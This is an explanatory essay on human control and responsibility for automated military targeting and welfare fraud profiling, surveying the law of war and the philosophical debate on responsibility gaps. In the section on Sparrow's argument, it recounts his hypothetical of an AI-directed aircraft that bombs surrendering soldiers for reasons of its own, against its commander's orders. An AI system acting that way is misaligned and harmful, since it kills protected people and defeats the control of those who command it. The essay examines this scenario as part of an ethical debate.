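# Human control and accountability for automated decisions in military targeting and mass data processing

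## How automated decisions are made in targeting and in mass data processing

A decision about a person or a target is automated when a machine's output determines what is decided, whether or not a human signs it. Armed forces make automated decisions when they launch weapons that use sensors to select targets. Welfare offices, tax authorities, banks and online platforms make them when they score large numbers of people and act on the scores. In both settings, people can lose their lives or incomes without anyone having considered their individual cases.

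The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of war, holds in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) that a human always decides to launch the attack and remains accountable for judging whether it is lawful. The ICRC disagrees with proponents of autonomous weapons who talk as if the machine decides. The phrase "automated decision" describes where an outcome comes from and does not imply that a machine deliberates.

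### The steps that both kinds of system share

Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to attacking it a "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) lists functions in this sequence that a machine can perform, including tracking and identifying potential targets, cueing operators to them, ranking them, timing when to fire and guiding the weapon in its final approach. A system that scores people fires no weapon, but it works in much the same order. It helps to start the explanation of both kinds of system with the data, which comes before the first step in the soldiers' sequence.

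1. **Data.** An organisation gathers sensor recordings or personal records.
2. **Profile.** Designers turn the data into a description of what the system should look for. They write it by hand as a rule, or they train a model that extracts a pattern from past examples.
3. **Score.** Software compares each new case with the profile and produces a number, or simply a match or no match.
4. **Threshold.** Someone fixes how close the match must be before anything happens.
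5. **Human review.** A person checks the output on the single case, before or after it takes effect. Some systems omit this step.
6. **Action.** The weapon strikes, or the payment stops.
7. **Aftermath.** Someone assesses the damage, hears an appeal or adjusts the system. Or nobody does.

Lowering the threshold lets the system catch more real targets but also produces more false positives, which are people or objects flagged wrongly. If the threshold is raised, the system makes fewer of these errors but misses more real targets. Only a profile that perfectly separated targets from non-targets would remove this trade-off.

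### A loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. These weapons predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

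Suppose an army wants a munition that attacks armoured troop carriers. Engineers record the carrier's shape, heat and radar reflection and use the recordings to build a target profile, which the British advocacy group Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) defines as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. They also set a threshold for how closely an object must match the profile. A commander then chooses an area and a number of hours, and launches the munition. Its software compares objects below with the profile, and the munition dives when one meets the threshold. Nobody looks at the sensor data before it does. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) describes this process as a way of carrying out a human decision to attack that named no specific time or place.

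How well this works depends on what else in the area resembles a troop carrier. According to the ICRC, a weapon that targets military submarines will seldom hit a merchant ship, because their signatures are unlikely to match. But soldiers also use ordinary utility trucks, and a weapon that targets those may well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. If the commander in the example could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to set the munition off, then however well it was engineered, the launch would be an indiscriminate attack.

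The munition destroys its own sensors when it strikes, so the army may never learn what it hit unless another aircraft is watching or troops later reach the wreck. Planners can also leave undecided whether anyone will track how that type of weapon performs over time. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed ten officials, each involved in building a different AI project for the Pentagon, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment, according to the Arizona radio station KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, so its results can't be generalized to the Pentagon as a whole.

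### A system that flags benefit claimants

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. For example, a welfare agency might profile its claimants for fraud.

The agency pools claim forms, tax records, addresses and the results of earlier fraud investigations. A contractor trains a model on the investigated cases, and the model learns which combinations of features went with proven fraud. Past investigators chose those cases based on their suspicions. If they suspected lone parents more than others, the records contain more fraud by lone parents than a random check would have found.

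The model gives each current claimant a score between 0 and 1. Managers set the threshold, and they may base it on the size of their staff. If investigators can open 2,000 files a month, managers choose a threshold that flags 2,000 claimants. A caseworker may then read each flagged file and look for an explanation. In a cheaper version, the software suspends the payment and sends a letter.

A flagged claimant might do seasonal work on two farms, so her earnings vary from month to month and her record resembles those of people who hid income. A caseworker could clear this up in a ten-minute phone call. The manager who set the threshold knew roughly how many flags to expect but nothing about her. If her payments stop, she can appeal, but only if she can find out why they stopped and can manage without the money while she waits.

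### What a human knows at each point

Humans make choices throughout both sequences. They choose the data, the profile and the threshold; the area and duration of a weapon's flight or the population that an agency scores; and whether anyone must approve the result. The earlier they make a choice, the more they must rely on knowledge of a class of cases instead of the particular case. An engineer knows the type of vehicle and the results of trials, and a commander knows the area as reconnaissance last described it. Only someone who looks at the case close to the moment of action can know what is in front of the sensor.

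ICRC's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that the vehicle or victim triggers the strike, not the user. Lawyers disagree about when an "attack" with such a weapon begins. The ICRC holds that it begins at activation, because that is the last point at which a human can make the assessments the law requires. On this view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period, and allow for foreseeable changes. This is possible only if very little can vary, so the ICRC wants limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of strikes.

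Facts can change quickly between a weapon's activation and its impact. A civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it is used that way. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for single tanks, because the human approved an attack on a formation.

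The welfare case has the same structure but differs in several ways. A file can wait for human review. An agency can also restore a payment, though the claimant may have lost their home in the meantime, but a strike cannot be undone. Enemies also try to deceive or disrupt weapons with decoys, jamming and hacking. The ICRC concludes that these systems are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime, so an error rate from a test range is a poor guide to the battlefield. Welfare systems have a different weakness, which is their scale. An agency can run its model on every claimant in the country, so even a low error rate affects a great many people.

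### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for the human's place in the sequence refer to a "loop". A human is in the loop when they must approve each action, on the loop when they can only interrupt, and out of the loop when they have no part in the sequence after activation.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a human intervening in those steps. This wording goes back to the Pentagon's 2012 Directive 3000.09. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the directive's 2023 revision changed "human operator" to "operator", though it still defines an operator as a person. The US Congressional Research Service points out that the Pentagon's categories depend on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. It equates full autonomy with a human out of the loop, but the Pentagon's 2023 definition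 of an autonomous weapon, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also expressly includes weapons with a human on the loop, which an operator supervises and can override. In the Pentagon's terms, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which Just Security matches roughly to a human in the loop.

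Autonomous weapons do not require AI. Under the ICRC's definition, which is close to the American one, a landmine is a crude autonomous weapon, and so is a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles in automatic mode. A weapon that only navigates autonomously does not qualify. Apart from mines, militaries have generally used autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present and almost always with a human supervising. The ICRC regards loitering munitions as part of a move away from these practices. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade. The Turkish outlet Anews reports that their experts now have until 2028 to develop an instrument, whose legal force is undecided.

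A decision support system is software that proposes targets, scores or actions for a human to approve or reject. The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons excludes such software. The benefit system is a decision support system when a caseworker reads each flagged file, but not when the software suspends payments by itself. Formally, the distinction depends on whether a human must act between the output and the effect. In practice, the human step can become a formality. A caseworker who signs every flag unread has approved each case, but the software has determined every decision. The same difficulty arises in European data protection law, because it gives people special protection against decisions based solely on automated processing.

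An observer cannot tell how much control a human has over a weapon by looking at its hardware. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone with an "operator on the loop", and the drone can reportedly complete a whole mission alone. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on each target, which puts the human in the loop. The manufacturer of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone states that a human operator conducts its precision strikes, but a 2021 UN report on the war in Libya led some analysts to conclude that the drone had attacked retreating forces with no data link to an operator. The manufacturer disputes this. Much of the evidence about human control comes from companies that sell the weapons and from parties to a war, and outsiders can seldom check it.

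### The three rules of the law of war

Three rules govern every attack, with whatever weapon.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** they may not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
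- **Precautions:** they must do everything feasible to verify the target, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Applying each rule requires facts about a particular place and time. A tank is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one in an hour, but a hotel is one only while troops are using it. The duty to call off an attack depends on someone watching who can still intervene, and the ICRC argues that instructions issued beforehand are not enough to meet it. The law of war does not apply to the welfare agency, which must instead follow administrative, data protection and equality law.

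### Four kinds of responsibility

When an automated decision harms someone, the question "who is responsible?" can have four different answers.

On most accounts of moral responsibility, a person deserves blame only if he or she had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what might follow. Criminal responsibility requires a court to convict an individual of a defined offence, normally with proof of a guilty state of mind. The law of war also holds commanders criminally responsible if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate in the ordinary sense. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible if the swarm in the tank example broke the law.

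State responsibility means that a state is answerable under international law for what its armed forces and agencies do, and must make reparation for its breaches, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Administrative responsibility requires a public body to explain a decision, correct it and sometimes pay compensation, and officials can lose their posts.

In practice, one kind of responsibility can exist without another. The agency may repay the farm worker in full even though nobody behaved badly. A government may compensate a bereaved family and prosecute nobody. A claim that "no one is responsible" for a harm may therefore be true of one kind of responsibility and false of another.

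### Control over each case, or over the system

The main disagreement is about where in the process humans must have control. One view is that they must control each individual case at the time of use. *Operationalising human control*, published on the military education site Grounded Curiosity, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use, and that autonomous systems may therefore have to run at human speed. It also argues that the user must understand both the weapon and the surroundings in which it will operate.

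The rival view is that control over the system is enough. People choose the data, test the profile, set the threshold, confine the system to suitable conditions and watch the results. American policy leans this way. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without requiring constant control. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the environment. A ship's crew has seconds to stop an incoming missile, and requiring a sailor to approve each shot would add delay and very little knowledge. A welfare agency can reasonably argue that a tested threshold treats claimants more evenly than caseworkers with different temperaments would. The farm worker can reply that even a well-tested average contains no information about her in particular.

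The ICRC takes an intermediate position. It does not ask for human approval of every strike, but it would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot predict. It would confine the rest to objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and with a human able to step in wherever feasible. These limits make the class of possible targets so narrow that knowing the class tells users almost as much as examining each target would. That may work for radars in an empty desert, but an agency that scores a whole population cannot narrow it in a comparable way, because the circumstances that make a claimant innocent are often ones that nobody thought to record.

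## The argument that no one may be responsible for what a machine decides

In the examples of the munition and the benefit system, people made choices long before anyone came to harm, and none of them chose the harm. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is morally responsible for certain harms of this sort, although somebody ought to be. They call this a responsibility gap.

To establish a responsibility gap, a philosopher has to show that everyone who might be responsible for a harm has a valid excuse and that someone should still answer for it. An ordinary accident, such as lightning killing a hiker, leaves no gap because nobody ought to be responsible for it.

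1. A person is morally responsible for a harm only if he or she had enough control over what led to it and could have foreseen it.
2. A system that learns, or that has very many interacting parts, can deprive its makers and users of that control and foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. There is nobody else to hold responsible.
5. So no one is responsible for some of the harm that such systems do.

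This becomes an objection to the systems only if we add the moral premise that someone ought to be responsible for harm of this kind.

### How learning weakens control

The argument goes back to 2004, when Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* how societies divide responsibility for machines between makers and operators. The operator is responsible for what a machine does within its specification, and the maker is responsible when it departs from the specification. For example, if a candle burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

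Matthias thinks learning systems upset this division. A programmer who writes conventional software line by line can find an error and correct it. The designer of a neural network gets a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, and can find out what the network has learned only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, often while it is already in use. It has to make errors to improve, so its designer must allow them. Users are no better able to find and correct errors if the system works too fast for them to follow or has information they lack.

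One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but could not have predicted this particular wait. Matthias argues that a statistical fact about lifts in general does not help decide who is responsible for a single failure.

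A weak point in Matthias's argument is that we don't usually require people to foresee the particular victim before we hold them responsible. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street is responsible for the injuries without knowing who was walking below. Similarly, a manufacturer who knows that a few lifts in every hundred will perform badly can foresee that somebody will be stranded, though not who. Matthias also describes a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its designers made it prone to false alarms because a missed cancer is worse, and he concludes that they are not responsible for the false alarms if users knew the program's limits. But the designers chose to have more false alarms, much as a manager does by lowering the threshold of a fraud model. If foreseeing the type of harm is enough for responsibility, learning systems provide far fewer excuses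 than Matthias supposes.

### Sparrow's search for someone to put on trial

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applies the argument to war. He imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine does this for reasons of its own, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, and not because of a targeting error or a confused order. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when the attacker is a machine.

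The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, the buyer takes on the risk. A weapon that learns from experience may also do things that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do with artillery, where whoever orders the fire accepts that some shells may miss. Sparrow thinks this comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence such a weapon without determining what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to punish her for its choices.

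The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. To hold someone responsible is to treat them as a fit subject for punishment, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that we could pity. Telling a grieving relative that no one oils the robot's gears any more would not show that it had suffered enough. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and its destruction in war should then concern us as much as the death of a human soldier.

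Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to deserve punishment. He expects the weapons to reach a similar intermediate stage and stay there for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow also defends the moral premise that an army, to fight justly, must ensure that someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes. Otherwise, he argues, it treats its enemies like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and for what reasons. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He concludes that an army that uses such weapons wrongs either the people they kill or the officer who takes the blame.

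Sparrow did not apply this conclusion to the weapons of 2007, which he regarded as similar to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The munition that hunts troop carriers belongs in this group, because its software compares shapes with a profile that people made. He also thought that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed armies to drop the requirement. Even with approval, it is unclear how much a fighter pilot is to blame for firing at an icon that software wrongly labelled hostile. The same doubt arises with any decision support system.

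### The problem of many hands

Assigning responsibility was difficult long before machine learning. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for them. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) extended the idea to software, which large teams write and companies assemble from each other's components. She listed three further obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

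Many hands and machine learning can each produce a gap without the other. A programmer working alone on a system that learns could face Matthias's problem, while a ministry that uses only paper forms could face Thompson's, even if everyone in it behaves predictably, because each official makes only a small part of the decision. The remedies also differ. An organisation can reduce the problem of many hands by putting a named person in charge and recording who did what. It deals with unpredictable learning by testing the system, limiting where it operates or stopping it from learning after delivery.

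In practice, responsibility gaps often occur together with the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a harm. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes a partly automated car whose driver depends on a car maker, a software company, a machine learning supplier, data from other drivers and several public agencies. If the car crashes, each party may reasonably say that they could not have predicted or prevented it. *Technologically Blurred Accountability?* (Köhler, Roughley and Sauer, 2017) defines a responsibility gap broadly enough to include cases in which several people deserve some blame but too little to match the harm. Under this definition, many hands can create a gap even when some people are responsible.

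### Which kind of responsibility is missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that philosophers have concentrated too much on blame, and they distinguish four gaps.

A culpability gap exists when nobody deserves blame for a wrong because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Matthias and Sparrow are mainly concerned with this gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that if people can regularly avoid blame, they will have less reason to be careful, and victims will be less likely to be compensated.

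A moral accountability gap exists when people cannot explain their own actions to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may not be able to tell a patient why she made the diagnosis, even if the diagnosis is right and nobody has done anything wrong.

A public accountability gap is a similar failure by officials, who owe explanations to citizens, parliaments and courts. In an automated agency, much of the discretion that caseworkers had over individual claims has moved to the programmers who translate the law into software and the analysts who handle the data. The public seldom sees their work, and many are employed by private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American welfare systems, in which contractors could not or would not say why their software had failed.

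The active responsibility gap exists before any harm occurs, when people who build or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it. A soldier may know the law of war and still misuse a new weapon because his training was poor or his superiors pressured him.

These distinctions matter because a remedy for one gap may leave the others open. A compensation fund pays victims but gives them no explanation. Even if engineers can fully interpret a program after an accident, its users may have had no way to predict its behavior beforehand.

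The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* that as robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but often no one will deserve it. He cites psychological studies in which people tended to punish according to what wrongdoers deserved, even if they claimed to favour deterrence. In his view, retributive punishment is appropriate only for those who intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it, and often neither the robot nor its makers will meet that standard. Large teams make this worse, because each member carries only a small and weakened share of the blame.

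Danaher separates the question of who deserves punishment from the question of who pays compensation. He thinks legislators could close most compensation gaps with insurance funds or with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it wasn't at fault, but they can't make someone deserve punishment in the same way. He fears that angry people will choose scapegoats or lose trust in the courts. He also warns that manufacturers could design robots to attract the blame, since some experiments found that people blamed a robot more when it looked human and less when it explained what it was doing.

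Danaher accepts that if nobody deserves punishment, his argument does not show that a guilty person escapes it. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) goes further by challenging the authority of retributive intuitions. Whether or not that challenge succeeds, the risk of scapegoating remains as long as people have those intuitions.

### Whether the commander has lost control

Several critics deny that makers and users lose control in the way the argument requires. Himmelreich (2019) objects that the argument wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander can prevent the harm by not deploying the weapon. Himmelreich also begins to argue more generally that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

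Sparrow could reply that this gives the commander control over the launch, but not over whether the weapon then bombs people who are surrendering. A general who sends out a reliable soldier could also have kept him in barracks, but we do not automatically blame the general if the soldier unexpectedly murders a prisoner. Unlike the weapon, the soldier can bear the blame himself, but the absence of another culprit does not make the commander guilty. Her guilt depends on whether she had reason to expect that the weapon might attack people who were surrendering.

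Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, argue that an officer who launches an autonomous weapon would usually be responsible for what it does. They reject Sparrow's reading of child soldiers. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings that followed. Giving a child a weapon is negligent even when the cause is just, because using it properly takes skill and moral judgment that a child lacks. By the same reasoning, an officer is responsible if she launches a weapon she knows to be unpredictable. They allow that a real gap in responsibility can arise when nobody could have foreseen the danger. That may have been true of the parents of two ten-year-old boys who killed a toddler in England in 1993, but those parents, unlike the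 officer, had not armed anyone or sent them anywhere.

The more engineers warn that learning weapons are unpredictable, the harder it is for a commander to claim she could not have known that one might err. Not knowing the exact error in advance excuses her only if everyone had good reason to trust the weapon. I see no easy way for those who argue that no one may be responsible to answer this objection.

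Other critics focus on institutions rather than prediction. Marcus Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by placing the weapon within the chain of command, where people at several levels share responsibility for what it does. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, whereas software can record the information it processed and the options it rejected. Those records give investigators evidence against a commander. The point about records is fair, but investigators cannot tell from a log whether a hurried officer thought about what appeared on the screen. The essay treats insufficient predictability as the real ethical problem.

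The philosopher Seumas Miller thinks even unpredictable, self-learning weapons may be acceptable under restricted conditions. A commander who sends one into an area with only enemy warships does not need to know which ship it will attack.

### Whether responsibility needs control, and whether machines can bear it

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person could take a prestigious office and agree in advance to answer for whatever the weapon does, despite having no other causal link to its actions. Victims' relatives would then know who had accepted responsibility, but that person would not obviously be guilty. If the office-holder can forbid a launch, she already has some control, and the agreement mainly makes her duty explicit. If she can't, she has volunteered to take the blame for something she could not prevent.

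In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new kinds of technology. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer also argue that our everyday concepts of responsibility are robust. They are right that we demand explanations, apologies and changes of practice as well as assigning blame. A defender of the gap can accept this and still ask whether anyone deserves punishment for the bombing of the surrendering soldiers.

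Critics also dispute the premise that machines cannot be responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* challenges the assumption that a robot could not be a proper subject of punishment. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* instead argues that Sparrow relies on an incoherent picture of a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the weapon makes no genuine decisions, its behaviour results from other people's choices, and we should examine those. This objection fits existing target-recognition software well, since we can explain what the software does without crediting it with reasons of its own.

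### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths will leave nobody to blame, but they deny that this rules out the weapons. They begin with the example of a bridge that collapses. If a driver caused the collapse by driving a 7-ton truck across it despite a 5-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause was a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is responsible, because a bridge strong enough to survive it would have wasted money that people needed elsewhere.

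They call the required degree of reliability the "tolerance level". For a weapon, it might allow one attack on a non-combatant for every 100 on combatants. Regulators would set the limit, engineers would build the weapon to meet it, and commanders would use it only in the conditions for which it was approved. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths, but nobody would be to blame for deaths that occurred without such a failure. Someone might still owe compensation for those deaths, just as a drug company may owe it to a patient who suffers a known side effect of a drug it was justified in selling.

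The hard question is when a state may impose such a risk on foreign civilians who never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller do not think saving lives overall is enough to justify this. They borrow an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a small risk of death, and add a policy of their own.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
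| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
| Higher risk for a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other 1 million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | No risk for 10 million, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Raising the risk for a minority saves nine more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would have been if the government had done nothing, and nobody could justify that to them individually. The unequal reduction makes everyone safer, though some gain more than others. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons could do the same. Soldiers who stay at home escape the danger of combat, and civilians on the other side also benefit if the weapons kill fewer of them unjustly than human troops would. States may therefore use the weapons only if doing so reduces the risk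 to those civilians, and must make the remaining risk as low as is technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller report that experts disagree about the factual question of whether any weapon meets these conditions. Knowing the error rate per strike would not be enough to answer it. If an army halves its error rate but launches three times as many strikes because the weapons are cheap, the expected number of wrongful strikes rises by half. An average for all civilians can also hide an increased risk to a minority, such as people who drive trucks that resemble military ones.

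The same problem is more serious for profiling. A fraud model may lead to fewer wrongful investigations overall than random checks would, but subject honest people with irregular earnings to many more. For them, the model is like the policy that raises the risk for a minority. An agency that wants to rely on Simpson and Müller's defence would have to compare each group's risk before and after it introduced the model.

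Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that Simpson and Müller have restated the difficulty instead of solving it, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for such systems. They also fear that "technologically feasible" leaves the decision to engineers. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of what good practice requires, partly because a profession may judge its own members too kindly.

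A single wrong strike cannot show whether a weapon is within its error limit. Investigators would need to know how often that type of weapon errs, and an army can't establish that rate if it doesn't check what its munitions hit.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Peter Königs (2022) asks the more general question of why responsibility gaps should trouble us. He asks those who claim that such gaps exist to specify when they occur, and he argues that neither the gaps' consequences nor the rules of just war give the grounds for concern that people suppose. His challenge is fair where everyone has taken proper care, but it has less force where people only say they have.

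### A drilling truck mistaken for a rocket launcher

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition that recognises truck-mounted rocket launchers. The supplier retrains the munition's software every month on recordings from recent flights. A commander sends one over a valley for 90 minutes. It dives on a well-drilling truck whose folded mast looks like a set of launch tubes, and kills four of the drilling crew.

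Whether there is a culpability gap depends on what happened before the launch. If the commander had seen photographs of drilling trucks in the valley and launched anyway, she was reckless, and the fact that the software had learned its profile from data does not excuse her. If the supplier's engineers had noticed that the latest version confused masts with launch tubes, and a manager shipped it to meet a deadline, the manager is to blame.

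Now suppose nobody did anything so bad. A contractor labelled a few cranes as launchers, an engineer skipped one test, and an officer filed the aid agency's notice about the drilling crew in the wrong folder. The strike would not have happened without all three lapses. Each person deserves some blame, but hardly as much as four deaths would warrant. This is the problem of many hands, and it could have arisen even with a printed target list. An investigator should also ask who designed a process in which three small mistakes could kill people, because that person may deserve more blame than the other three.

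Finally, suppose that everyone took proper care. The army tested the new version, surveyed the valley that morning and kept to a limit on errors that met Simpson and Müller's conditions. On their view, nobody is to blame. Sparrow would still hold the commander responsible for the decision to launch, as he would with artillery. He would see a responsibility gap only if the munition had acquired goals of its own and pursued them against her orders, which is far from what happened here.

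If the critics are right, little remains of the culpability gap beyond blameless accidents and the shortfall in responsibility that can arise when many people contribute to a harm. The public accountability gap remains. To find out which of these stories is true, the families would need the version of the software used that day, the supplier's test results, the reconnaissance photographs and the misfiled notice. But the munition has destroyed itself, the supplier may have overwritten the old version, and the army may classify the rest. Outsiders could then not tell a reckless commander from a careful one. The farm worker faces a similar problem if the contractor keeps its model secret. The agency may restore her payments and apologise, but she may still never learn whether someone made a mistake or the system worked as its managers intended.

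## What is lost when no one weighs the individual case

Some philosophers and lawyers would object to the strike that killed the drilling crew even if the army had taken care at every step and its munitions made fewer mistakes than human pilots do. They hold that before a soldier kills someone, or an official takes away someone's income, a human being should consider that individual and judge that the reasons for acting apply. A rule might produce equally good results on average, but they think it would still deprive people of the individual consideration they are entitled to.

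This objection is supposed to hold however good the software becomes, so it does not depend on accuracy. If caseworkers catch mistakes that software misses, an agency has a reason to employ them, but better software would remove that reason.

### A human decision before each killing

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argues that states and soldiers must not let an automated process start using lethal force unless humans have judged that force legitimate "in each and every case". He separates the empirical question of whether a machine could make such decisions well enough from the moral question of whether it should make them at all. He thinks no level of performance would justify letting a machine make them.

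He argues in part that the rules of the law of war need interpretation. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. ICRC guidance sets three tests for this: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, cause it directly, and be designed to help one side against the other. A shopkeeper who shoots at looters may directly cause serious harm, but he isn't trying to help either side. To tell him from a guerrilla, an observer has to understand why he is shooting.

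Asaro also appeals to due process, which he describes as the right to question a rule, and how it is applied in a particular case, in front of people who can understand the objection. He thinks similar arguments might apply to automated deportation, eviction and denial of healthcare.

The comparison with due process fits an eviction better than an air strike. Unlike a tenant before a judge, an enemy soldier can't speak to the pilot, and the law lets the pilot kill him because he is a combatant, whatever he is like as an individual. An officer who approves an attack on a column of tanks considers whether they are enemy tanks, whether the crews are surrendering and who else is nearby, but she does not weigh the case of each driver. For combatants, then, the individual attention Asaro wants to protect is fairly limited even when humans make every decision.

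Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, put a related argument to the UN Human Rights Council. He asks whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill, even if they obey the law and save lives on average. If it is, he thinks nothing else could justify it, even against enemy fighters. He describes the underlying belief that a person must decide to kill and take moral responsibility for each life lost. Soldiers also sometimes show mercy that the law does not require, and Heyns fears that machines built to meet the legal minimum would never do more.

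Heyns, in a later article quoted by Renic and Schwarz (2023) in *Crimes of Dispassion*, bases the objection on human dignity. A person whom a machine is about to kill has no chance, however small, of appealing to the enemy's humanity. But someone under an artillery barrage has no such chance either. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it matters morally whether a human or a machine kills a combatant, and they ask whether the critics' concerns apply equally to long-range weapons guided by humans. Their own explanation is that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only to other humans, who can understand the value of a life. This distinguishes the machine from the distant gunner, but it relies on an unwritten contract between enemies, and someone who doubts that machines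 are special will also doubt that the contract excludes them.

Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect*. He accepts that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit, but still defends the intuition that such targeting is wrong.

### Acting for the right reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue against autonomous weapons partly on the grounds that nobody can write moral judgment down as a complete set of rules, because it takes judgment to see when a rule has an exception. This objection is weaker now that engineers train many systems on examples instead of writing rules for them. But training gives no assurance that a system will judge correctly in a case unlike any of the examples.

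Purves and his co-authors also raise an objection that would apply even to a machine that always chose as a good soldier would. They imagine a racist who joins the army to kill people of a certain race but attacks only lawful targets, and a sociopath who follows the law of war without any sense that killing matters. Neither man does anything forbidden, but a policy of recruiting such people would disturb most of us. Purves and his co-authors think that deploying autonomous weapons resembles such a policy, because a machine cannot act for moral reasons. They connect this with the traditional requirement that people who fight a just war have the right intentions.

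They think the lack of right reasons always counts against the weapons, but they do not call for an absolute ban, because a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh that objection. They accept the awkward consequence that their objection would apply to a landmine that could distinguish soldiers from children but not to an ordinary one, because only the more sophisticated mine chooses whom to kill. They reply that this mine's benefits to civilians count in its favour.

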